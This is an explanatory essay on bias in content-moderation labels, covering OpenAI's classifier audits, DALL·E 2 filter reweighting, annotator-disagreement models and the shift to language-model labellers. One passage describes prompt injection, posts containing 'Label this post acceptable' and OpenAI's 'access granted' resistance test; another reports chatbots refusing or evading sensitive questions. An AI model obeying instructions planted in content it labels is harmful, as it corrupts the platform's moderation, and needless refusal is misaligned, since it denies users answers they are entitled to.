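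Newer moderation models don't all share the older classifiers' bias against women. In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) gave the GCC pictures to models that follow written instructions and explain their decisions. Two of the models were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women. A client that replaces its classifier therefore can't assume that earlier test results still apply, even if its guidelines and annotators are the same.

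## Corrections that have been tried

Clearer guidelines, local annotators, specially selected pools and hints about dialect can all prevent bad labels. A client that has already found a shared error has to repair it in the labels, the choice of training data or the model.

### OpenAI's checks on contracted labels

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service, which scores text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The annotators came from unnamed contractors. Sama, an annotation firm, may have been one of these contractors. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 450*, Sama's workers in Nairobi labelled graphic sexual and violent text for OpenAI's moderation classifiers from November 2021, and OpenAI got the final data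 in March 2022.

The guidelines divided the broad categories into narrower ones. Under hate, annotators could choose between threats, derogatory stereotypes, neutral mentions of a group and hateful remarks quoted for comment. Only threats and stereotypes counted as violations, so an annotator who saw "gay" in a harmless sentence could label it a neutral mention without marking it as a violation. OpenAI also held regular sessions on borderline cases and on texts where its own auditors disagreed with the annotators, then added examples to the guidelines. As the client, OpenAI could correct misreadings in these sessions, whereas a manager's misreading could spread through the alignment meetings in Sofia.

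The researchers found random audits inefficient. Only 0.17% of a random sample of users' texts was hateful, so an annotator who never used that label would be right 99.8% of the time, and an audit of 100 random texts would have an 84% chance of including no hateful text. For each category, the auditors therefore drew ten texts that annotators had labelled as violations and ten that the model rated more than 50% likely to be violations. They then calculated an F1 score, treating their own labels as correct.

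An audit of ten items can easily miss over-flagging, so the audits have to be repeated. In the invented dataset of 10,000 images, an audit of ten random pictures labelled "indecent" would have a 48% chance of including at least one of the mislabelled same-sex couples, and five such audits together would have a 96% chance.

To catch the remaining mistakes, OpenAI periodically split its training data in half, trained a model on each half and had it score the other. The researchers flagged every text on which the model disagreed with the label and audited some of them. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, annotators labelled all the flagged texts again. This resembles confident learning, but people relabel the flagged items rather than letting software delete them. Relabelling is safer because the flagged labels are sometimes correct.

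Like confident learning, the method would probably miss the mislabelled texts about same-sex couples, because both models would learn the mistake. The 30% rule can also leave known problems in place. If 250 of 1,000 flagged texts had the wrong label, the audit would probably find an error rate below 30%, and most of the 250 labels would stay wrong. Markov and colleagues don't report how many labels their checks changed.

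### Testing OpenAI's classifier on identity words

Early versions of the classifier labelled the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Before each release, OpenAI's staff tried to make the classifier fail, a practice called red-teaming. They found that words such as "black" raised the hate score even when they might have nothing to do with race, as in "I hate black cats!".

Some of these mistakes probably came from the choice of data. The phrase "all immigrants" appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, and the classifier learned to treat the phrase itself as hate, which could have happened even if every label was correct.

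The researchers responded with artificial sentences built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". A sentence counted as hateful if its subject was a group of people, such as Latinos, and as safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the classifier's score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551. This score, the area under the precision-recall curve, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a classifier finds most violations with few false alarms. Adding another 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's users raised it to 0.843, though the test also consisted of users' texts and so favoured this kind of data.

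These scores measure how well the classifier detects hate in general, so they can't show how much the bias shrank. Markov and colleagues concede that some bias remained. The word "gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" could raise the score for sexual content. The templates may be part of the cause. Dixon and colleagues had added harmless text about the affected groups, but in the templates OpenAI describes, every sentence about a real group is hateful. A classifier could still learn from them to treat the group's name as evidence of hate.

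### The DALL·E 2 filters

A biased filter can also affect what other models learn. When OpenAI prepared hundreds of millions of captioned pictures to train DALL·E 2, an image generator, it used classifiers to remove violent and sexual ones. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company would rather lose harmless pictures than keep bad ones. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

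Filtering the pictures made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and the word "man" 6% less frequent. Given the prompt "a ceo", a generator trained on the unfiltered pictures produced more men than women, while one trained on the filtered pictures produced almost only men.

OpenAI suggests two possible causes, which resemble the two problems at Clarifai. The original pictures may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, or the classifiers may have been biased against pictures of women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers the next version, also mentions biases the filter may have learned in training. Counting words in captions can't distinguish between these causes.

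OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting, which makes a picture count more in training if the filter removed many similar ones. The weight is 1 divided by the share of such pictures that the filter kept. Here is an invented example:

| Picture shows | Before filtering | Share kept | After filtering | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One woman | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |
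| One man | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 1.11 | 1,000 |
| A same-sex couple | 20 | 0% | 0 | None possible | 0 |

Weighting can restore the balance between women and men in the remaining pictures, but it can't make up for the missing pictures of couples, because there are none left to weight.

OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and weighted each picture by the first probability divided by the second. A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data got a weight of 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2). This method did not require sorting the pictures into groups. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak so that it would recognise broad categories of pictures rather than learn the filter's exact rule. With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values.

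Reweighting can restore word counts while a narrower group is still missing. If the filter had removed every picture of two women kissing, extra weight on other pictures of women could bring "woman" back to its original frequency, but the generator would still have no such picture to learn from. Reweighting also leaves the filter unchanged, so it can help a company that trains an image generator but not a user whose holiday photo the same filter blocks.

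### Models that predict each annotator's label

Majority voting normally happens before training, so the classifier never sees the outvoted labels. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, moved the vote to the end. Their model learns to predict every annotator's label separately. (Davani later led the 21-country research as well.)

Suppose five annotators labelled the training data, and a man later posts "My husband kissed me on this beach ten years ago today". The model converts the post into a list of numbers. Five small output layers, each trained on one annotator's labels, use these numbers to predict how that annotator would label the post. If four predictions are "offensive" and one is "acceptable", a majority vote still gives "offensive", but the client can see that the annotators would probably disagree.

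Disagreement among the model's predicted labels can also help identify which posts need a human reviewer. It is measured by the variance of those labels, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the beach post and can't exceed 0.25. In the researchers' test on hate speech, the average variance was 0.170 when the model was wrong and 0.049 when it was right, so the beach post would be a good candidate for review. But if all five annotators had objected to same-sex couples, the variance would be zero, and the post would not be picked for review even though its label was wrong.

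The test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by about three of 18 annotators. The new model reached an F1 score of 59.5, against 57.3 for a classifier trained on majority labels, and took only about two minutes longer to train. It raised fewer false alarms but missed more hate speech.

| Model trained on | Share of flagged posts that were hateful | Share of hateful posts found |
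|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 50% | 69% |
| Each annotator's labels | 59% | 60% |

The two models disagreed on 1,945 posts. In 58% of them, the ordinary classifier had flagged a harmless post that the new model did not, and most of those posts contained slurs, names of social groups or similar words. Separate predictions may therefore reduce over-flagging of identity words. But a post counted as harmless if most annotators thought it was, and a test scored against the majority's labels can't show that the outvoted annotators were right. On GoEmotions, the new model did better on two of six emotions and worse on four.

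### Choosing whose predicted labels count

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the operator decide which annotators' predictions to use. Their model learned from 107,620 comments rated by 17,280 people, who had also stated their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. The operator fills the 12 seats of an imaginary jury by group or by individual. With invented ratings, the program would handle the post about the husband like this:

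1. Predict how every annotator would rate the post, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Suppose the prediction is 0.2 for each gay annotator and 1.6 for everyone else.
2. Fill the seats as the operator has specified, for instance with one gay juror and 11 others.
3. Draw random annotators who fit these seats and average their predicted ratings. The result is (1 × 0.2 + 11 × 1.6) / 12, or 1.48.
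4. Repeat the draw, for instance 100 times, and take the median of the averages. A result of 1 or more counts as toxic, so the program flags the post.

If the operator gives six seats to gay jurors, the average falls to 0.90 and the post stays up. With five, it is 1.02, just enough to flag the post. The program can search for this tipping point, so an operator can see how much a decision depends on who is on the jury.

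The predictions were fairly accurate, missing an annotator's real rating by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone. A version that used only annotators' groups missed by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. This fits the warning by Orlikowski and colleagues against treating annotators as typical members of a group. The improvement was particularly large for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

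Gordon and colleagues then asked volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit to put together juries, and analysed 16 of them. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the annotator pool would have supplied. On average, they reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that the annotators disagreed about more than usual. The choice of jury therefore affects the decisions, but the researchers had no independent standard for judging whether the new ones were better.

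A jury can include only people who labelled the data. If every annotator in a pool labels clothed same-sex couples "indecent", every jury drawn from that pool will do the same. Weighting has a similar limit, since it cannot restore a group that a filter has removed. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well on errors that most jurors share. The method also needs personal information that annotators may not want to give their employer, such as their sexual orientation.

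### Newer ways of learning from disagreement

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group annotators by how often they agree with one another and train a model to predict each group's label. The grouping uses only anonymous ID numbers, so it needs no personal information. In one Nigerian Pidgin dataset, it sorted 11 annotators into three groups. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, they report significantly better performance than with majority labels or a separate prediction for each annotator.

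They, too, treated majority labels as the correct answers, which is a particular problem in part of their hate speech data. In five of the languages, when four annotators split two-two, the item was labelled "hate" if either pair had chosen that label. A model whose answer matched the two more lenient annotators would be marked wrong.

Overall agreement is also a poor way to find annotators who disagree about only one subject. In the invented dataset of images, a prejudiced annotator and one who followed the guidelines would have a higher kappa than two unprejudiced annotators who made occasional random mistakes. The grouping method would therefore treat the first pair as more alike.

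Language models can now imitate individual annotators from a few examples. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) put some of an annotator's earlier labels into the prompt, asked the model to predict the next one, and found this effective. The work was an entry in a competition on learning from disagreement, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. The 2025 tasks included irony and sarcasm but not moderation, so the results don't show how well the technique works on hate speech or indecency.

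One dataset in the competition came from a project with a more promising way to separate mistakes from differences of opinion. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label, then judged whether every explanation, including their own, made sense. In moderation, an annotator who labelled a same-sex kiss "indecent" would have to give a reason, which colleagues could compare with the guidelines. If all the annotators held the same view, however, they might accept the explanation without questioning it.

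### Automatic debiasing and relabelling

A client can keep its biased labels and try to correct the model during training. Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested this in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), using about 86,000 tweets from a collection in which annotators had often labelled African American English as abusive. One method trained the classifier alongside a simple model that was given only a tweet's estimated dialect, to encourage the classifier to rely on other clues. Other methods kept only a third of the tweets, such as those that were hardest for a classifier to learn.

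The researchers compared these methods with changing the labels. They took 8,260 tweets labelled toxic and used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite them in white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the new version non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed 954 labels. The table shows the false-alarm rate for tweets in African American English and, on a separate set of tweets, how much more often each classifier flagged tweets by Black authors than tweets by white authors.

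| Training data or method | False alarms, African American English | Extra flags for Black authors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| Training alongside a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 5.1 |
| Third without the most predictable tweets | 16.8% | 4.3 |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| Changed labels | 12.7% | 3.7 |

Relabelling did best on both measures while changing only about 1% of the labels, and no automatic method did well on both. But it beat the best automatic method on each measure by only one percentage point for false alarms and 0.6 points for the gap between authors, so the evidence that it is far superior is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

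The test labels came from the same annotators as the original training labels, so some apparent mistakes may have been correct decisions. The rewriting was also crude, because GPT-3 often removed swear words along with the dialect. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them on average. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice and recommend having the tweets labelled by people who speak the dialect.

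### Publishing who labelled the data

Outsiders can help find errors if they know how the labels were made. Cui and colleagues mention two standard formats for this information, Data Statements and Datasheets for Datasets, which record a dataset's language, the people involved and the procedure.

Because Google disclosed where the GoEmotions annotators came from, Surge AI could suggest a cause for the odd labels it found in the dataset. Google also released each annotator's labels under an anonymous number, so other researchers could use the disagreements to test new models. Outsiders who tested later versions of Perspective had no such information. Documentation doesn't correct labels, however, and the odd ones in GoEmotions were still there two years later.

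### Tumblr's settlement with New York City

Regulators can also force a company to look for bias. Tumblr, a blogging platform, banned adult content in 2018, and New York City's Commission on Human Rights began investigating soon afterwards. The commission claimed that the ban disproportionately affected LGBTQ+ users.

In the 2022 settlement, Tumblr agreed to hire an expert to check its moderation algorithms for bias, train its moderators in diversity and inclusion, and revise its appeals process, according to Engadget's *Tumblr will review its moderation algorithms after a porn ban-related settlement*. It also agreed to look for signs of bias in about 3,000 old cases in which users had successfully appealed a removal.

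Successful appeals are a convenient source of wrongly removed posts, but they leave out posts whose authors never appealed. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 1,000 posts by LGBTQ+ users and 1,000 by others, and that 20% of the first group appeal but 10% of the second. If every appeal succeeds, LGBTQ+ users will make up two-thirds of the cases, even though the filter made as many mistakes in each group. Different appeal rates could just as easily hide a real bias. The old cases may also be weak evidence about the current system, because Tumblr told Engadget that it replaced its algorithm after Automattic bought the company in 2019.

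### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage their training data properly, including how they annotate and label it. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them.

Ordinary content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. A platform that buys labels for a nudity filter therefore doesn't normally have to comply with Article 10. A company that used the same filter to screen job applicants' social media pages probably would. The rules for the listed uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

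### Whose standard a correction enforces

A New York company that overrules annotators in India replaces their judgement with its own. Miceli and Posada make a similar criticism of labelling instructions. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues argue that subjective tasks often have no single right answer, and that "enforcing a single ground truth sacrifices the valuable nuances" in annotators' judgements.

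Gordon and colleagues share the concern about outvoted annotators but insist that someone has to choose, because "it is impossible to create a classifier that makes every user happy". A platform must either show the beach photo or block it, and keeping the annotators' original labels is also a choice. They want the people who build classifiers to make that choice openly and take responsibility for it.

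The objection is strongest when a client asks for opinions and then treats the unwelcome ones as mistakes, and much weaker when the guidelines contain a clear rule. An annotator can disapprove of a same-sex kiss and still recognise that the rule allows it, so correcting the label doesn't require anyone to change their beliefs.

The guidelines themselves may still reflect one country's standards. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that much of OpenAI's data came from an American context and that they designed their categories to fit that context. Their category for illegal sexual activities mostly followed American law. Annotators in Nairobi who applied such guidelines perfectly would be enforcing American standards.

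Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that a single model could adjust its predictions to different value systems, so that a global platform could respect local cultures. This would give annotators' values more weight, but it could make the Clarifai mistake a deliberate policy. A filter that followed majority opinion in India might block the beach kiss there. Gay users in India are a minority whose views a majority vote would override, so the argument for protecting outvoted annotators applies to them too.

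The client is still responsible for what a jury decides, since the client chooses the jurors. Gordon and colleagues worry that platforms could use juries to avoid blame for unpopular decisions. They propose that platforms publish the composition of each jury so that users can challenge it, much as lawyers in an American court can challenge the removal of a juror.

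## Replacing contracted annotators with language models

A client that no longer trusts its annotators can try replacing them with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The client gives the model its guidelines and has it label every item.

### How a model labels from guidelines

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a language model for this purpose, in two sizes that anyone can download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with an ordinary moderation classifier, which never sees the guidelines and has to infer them from thousands of labelled examples. Gpt-oss-safeguard receives the guidelines with every item. A photo-sharing company could use it on the comments under users' pictures like this:

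1. The company writes a rule: "A comment is indecent only if it describes genitals or a sexual act. Kissing is acceptable, whatever the couple's sex."
2. The company's software sends the model this rule and one comment, such as "My husband kissed me on this beach ten years ago today".
3. The model writes out its reasoning, which might note that the comment mentions a kiss but no sexual act.
4. The model gives the label "acceptable", and the company's software decides what to do with the comment.

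A language model's reasoning can reveal a gap in the guidelines, for instance if it goes back and forth over whether a kiss counts as a sexual act. But OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning may contain made-up content that doesn't reflect the guidelines the model received.

The company can act on each label directly or collect the labels as training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the download page for the larger model, lists both live and offline labelling among its uses. To collect training data, the company might have the model label 100,000 old comments and then train a small, fast classifier on the results. That classifier would copy the language model's mistakes, just as it would have copied an annotator's.

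Checking everything on a large platform with gpt-oss-safeguard would take too much time and computing power. OpenAI has the same problem with Safety Reasoner, the internal tool it based the model on. In areas such as self-harm, small classifiers first pick out relevant material for Safety Reasoner to review. Safety Reasoner rechecks harmless items that the classifiers flag by mistake, but it never receives the violations they miss.

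### Accuracy in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI tested the models on its own policies, on the moderation dataset that Markov and colleagues released in 2022, and on ToxicChat, a set of messages people had sent to a chatbot. The last two columns give F1 scores.

| Model | Every policy right | 2022 moderation data (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
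| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before training for labelling | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first column understates the models' accuracy on individual policies, because each model received several policies at once and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the answer key on all of them. If there were ten policies and mistakes were independent, a model that was right 93% of the time on each policy would get all ten right on only about 48% of the texts. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so nobody outside the company can convert 46.3% into an accuracy per label.

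OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Good human labels were therefore still useful in late 2025, at least for difficult categories. Newer models have since replaced gpt-5-thinking, so the gap may have closed.

### How much work Meta has moved to models

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside vendors for content enforcement over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture, a consulting company, among the firms whose staff had reviewed posts. By June, language models had taken over half of all requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned for them to handle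 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Contractors whose agreements Meta doesn't renew are the first to lose work.

These figures cover one company and decisions about live posts, so they can't show how much commissioned labelling has left Nairobi or Manila. But Meta also trains its technology on reviewers' decisions, so if people review fewer posts, they also produce fewer labels.

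People keep the work that requires more responsibility. Meta says that experts will design, train and evaluate the systems, and that people will still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. OpenAI also relied on human experts' judgements to train Safety Reasoner.

### Advantages over a team of annotators

The strongest argument for using a model is that the client can more easily change its guidelines and relabel the data. Suppose a company wants three labels for each of 100,000 pictures and allows 36 seconds per label, the pace of the Indian moderators who view 800 items a day. The job takes annotators 3,000 hours. If the company then discovers that its guidelines didn't mention couples, it has to pay for much of the work again. With a model that accepts images, it could add a sentence to the guidelines and rerun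 the job.

Models are also cheap. In *Perception of Visual Content*, Pratama, Fan and Demartini (2025) paid crowd workers $373 to describe 1,886 pictures three times each, or 6.6 cents per description. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues spent €5,104 on more than 700,000 chatbot replies, including the cost of having other models judge them, or less than one euro cent per reply. The tasks were different, but the gap is large enough to explain much of the interest in replacing annotators with models.

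Replacing annotators with a language model removes their incentive to guess what a reviewer wants in order to protect an accuracy score or please a team lead. It also spares people from looking at disturbing pictures all day. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks better suited to technology. Someone must still audit a sample, but an auditor who checks 300 pictures sees far less disturbing material than the team that would have produced 300,000 labels.

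Meta also reports that, in early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The Financial Times reports smaller gains, with the systems making 13% fewer errors on average than human reviewers and finding 10% more violations. Critics inside the company told the newspaper that Meta was moving too fast, that the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts, and that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure their performance. Meta rejects these criticisms.

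A model can make fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall and still consistently mislabel one kind of image. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 images, 200 are harmless pictures of same-sex couples. If reviewers mislabelled 500 images at random and a model mislabelled only 200, the model would cut mistakes by 60%, but all 200 of its mistakes could be pictures of same-sex couples.

Unlike contracted annotators, language models may also follow instructions written in the posts they label, such as "Label this post acceptable". OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard for a similar weakness in a chat setting, using user messages designed to make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The larger version resisted 73% of these attempts and the smaller one 51%. The rates may differ when the models label posts, which is their intended use.

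### Slang that models marked as offensive

Forster, Quintino Gouveia and colleagues (2026), five postgraduate students at Sciences Po in Paris, compared human and model labels on 500 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network popular with the American far right. They took the posts from HateXplain, a dataset of posts that Mechanical Turk workers had labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech. Two students relabelled each post without seeing the earlier labels, and so did two chatbots, Grok and Claude.

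Both models labelled several posts as offensive that both students considered normal. One complained that people on social media aren't who they claim to be, and used a reclaimed form of the n-word. Another joked about giving up on taking out a set of knotless braids, and used "ghetto" and a swear word. The students took the hairstyle as a sign that the writer was Black and was making fun of herself. *Qualitative analysis*, the chapter with these examples, also describes a post that accused someone of working with neo-Nazis. Grok labelled it as hate speech against Jews.

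The totals show how far apart the standards were.

| Who labelled the posts | Posts counted | Share labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 500 | 47% |
| Claude | 500 | 35% |
| Crowd workers, majority label | 339 | 28% |
| Students, where both agreed | 339 | 6% |

On the 349 posts where the two students agreed, Claude chose the same label 54% of the time and Grok 38%. *Quantitative Analysis* treats the gap as a sign that the models set a low threshold for hate speech. But the crowd workers' share was much closer to Claude's than to the students', so the students may have been unusually lenient. Both students also mistakenly labelled a post about a school shooting "normal" although it contained slurs against Jews and Latinos, which they concede they may have missed.

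The instructions also differed. According to *Annotation*, the models got a two-sentence prompt with no definition of hate speech, whereas the students had first studied legal and platform definitions. The test is therefore closer to labelling from the vague instruction "Mark all indecent pictures" than to labelling from guidelines. The students don't say which versions of Grok and Claude they used, so it is impossible to tell how much newer versions have improved.

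It is also uncertain whether Black readers would have sided with the students, who guessed the writers' race from the text. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had 21 people from communities that have reclaimed one of three slurs label 100 texts for each slur. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Models may well be too strict about reclaimed language, but two students' agreement is a poor measure of how often this happens.

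*Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* tests models in a way that is closer to how a client would use them. The researchers gave models a written hate speech policy and simulated posts in which they varied the slurs, the users' demographics and other features. Larger models came close to the judgements of 1,854 people. Biases about particular words and groups remained, especially in smaller models. Chance and Chang got less encouraging results with definitions in the prompt. Written guidelines probably help a capable model with slang, but they don't make it reliable.

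### The same question in German and Zulu

The same guidelines may also work differently in different languages. In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Lipphardt and colleagues wrote 1,118 sensitive statements and questions about politics, religion, sexuality and similar subjects, translated them into 13 languages, and sent a selection to 15 models from 12 countries. They counted how often a model refused to reply ("hard moderation") or gave an evasive, partial or misleading reply ("soft moderation").

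In Zulu, 24.9% of the replies were evasive, compared with 14.3% in German. But German had the highest rate of outright refusals, at 13.3%, so the gap is smaller when both kinds are combined. The totals were 33.8% for Zulu and 27.6% for German. Portuguese had the lowest total, 22.4%.

The researchers suspect that the models had seen little Zulu in training and were cautious as a result. Zulu also builds long words from many parts, and when a model splits a harmless word into pieces, one piece may look like a forbidden term. Both explanations are speculative. The programs that judged the replies may also have been less accurate in Zulu than in German, which would distort the comparison.

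More importantly, the researchers studied chatbots' answers to users, not labels. A chatbot that dodges a question in Zulu might still label a Zulu post correctly. The researchers also defined soft moderation broadly. They included one model's reply of "I strongly disagree" to the claim that gay people are a burden to society, and few clients would call that reply a mistake.

The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which their developers have since replaced. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-safeguard suggest that the language problem persisted after some of them were replaced. On a translated general-knowledge exam, the larger model scored 83.5% in German, 81.6% in Hindi, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. The exam doesn't measure labelling, but a model that understands less of a language will probably mislabel more posts in it. Meta says its new systems work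 in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. These figures don't show how accurately the new systems label posts in a language such as Yoruba.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of language. On statements about sexuality from the German part of the collection, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused or evaded 54.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% for GPT-4.1. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) likewise found that seven moderation systems treated the same hate speech inconsistently. *Annotation* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to flag sentences that used slurs positively, while OpenAI's moderation service gave the same sentences low scores. Switching models may therefore change a client's moderation standard as much as switching annotator pools.

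### Pictures and couples

Pratama and colleagues compared human and machine annotations of photographs, though not for moderation. The 1,886 photographs showed everyday life in homes around the world, such as kitchens and people washing their hands. Three crowd workers tagged each picture, one program listed the objects in it, and another, BLIP, wrote a caption. The researchers then trained models to predict a home's region or income from these annotations and checked whether the models were wrong more often for some groups of pictures than for others.

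BLIP's captions gave the best predictions of region, and both kinds of machine annotation did best on income. Machine annotations worked better for pictures of activities, and human tags worked better for other scenes. The researchers conclude that machines can't yet replace human annotators. These results are weak evidence about current models, because BLIP dates from 2022 and is far less capable than today's systems. They are even weaker evidence about moderation, since a caption that helps to predict income may itself rely on a stereotype.

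Gpt-oss-safeguard couldn't have labelled Clarifai's photographs, because it only accepts text. The closest evidence on models that accept images is Zawadzka and Głomb's comparison of pictures of women and men, but it can't show how a model would treat a same-sex couple.

A matched-pair test could show whether a model was biased before it received a client's guidelines. The client would give the model the guidelines along with photographs of same-sex and opposite-sex couples, equally clothed and in the same poses. The client would know the model's instructions, unlike an outsider who tests a commercial classifier. If the guidelines clearly allow every picture and the model still flags more of the same-sex couples, the fault lies in what it learned earlier.

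### How models inherit annotators' mistakes

Models learn from human labels even when the client supplies none. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' correct judgements. Meta's models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online. In both cases, a mistake that the experts or reviewers shared can carry over into how the model interprets guidelines.

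Suppose the guidelines in the training data allow kissing, but the experts labelled 80% of same-sex kisses "indecent". A model would earn the reward on 20% of these items if it followed the guidelines, but could earn it on 80% if it learned to make an exception for same-sex couples. Training would favour the exception, although no client wrote it down. A later client might add "whatever the couple's sex" to its own guidelines and find that the model still flags some same-sex kisses.

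Experts' labels might be better than a contractor's, because a company needs fewer expert labels and can check each one more carefully. But if the experts also wrote the answer key for a test, the test can't reveal mistakes they share. Appeal decisions, such as Tumblr's old cases, may include few examples from groups that rarely complain.

### Several copies of one model

A client might run the model three times on each item and take the majority vote, as it would with annotators. This helps only with the random variation between runs. If a model labels a picture of a clothed same-sex couple "indecent" 90% of the time, the majority of three runs will be wrong 97.2% of the time. Unlike three annotators from one office, who at least have different upbringings, three copies of a model all have the same training.

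Different models can also make the same mistake. To detect evasive replies, Lipphardt and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and a small classifier they had trained for the task. Gemini labelled 15.7% of the replies evasive and GPT 16.7%, while the small classifier labelled 53.9% evasive. Two people checked more than 12,000 of the classifications and judged the small classifier right in 91% of cases. The researchers think the two chatbots missed evasive replies because they tend to write in the same cautious style. In a majority vote among the three models, the chatbots would outvote the classifier whenever they agreed with each other.

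The small classifier may also make mistakes. Its evasive training examples came from replies to unsafe prompts and many of the others from replies to harmless ones, so it could partly have learned to recognise sensitive topics. But it flagged only 13.2% of an uncensored model's replies to the same kinds of prompts, so topic alone can't explain its results.

Mistakes also spread further with models, because every platform that downloads the same model gets its errors. Two annotation firms in different countries may misread different rules, and a platform that uses one firm isn't affected by the other's errors. Platforms that use the same model may also share guidelines, since OpenAI has published ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard on subjects such as graphic sexual content and harmful body ideals.

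Crowd workers can bring a model's mistakes into a dataset without the client's knowledge. A worker paid per task can paste each post into a chatbot and copy the answer. Suppose 40% of the workers on a platform do this with the same chatbot, and three random workers label each post. The chance that at least two of the three labels come from the chatbot is 35.2%, so the chatbot decides the majority vote on about a third of the posts.

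Gold questions are a poor way to detect annotators who use chatbots, because a chatbot will usually answer the easy ones correctly. High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out chatbot use either, and might even be a sign of it. A client that recruited Swahili speakers for their knowledge of Kenyan slang could end up paying human rates for a chatbot's interpretation of it.
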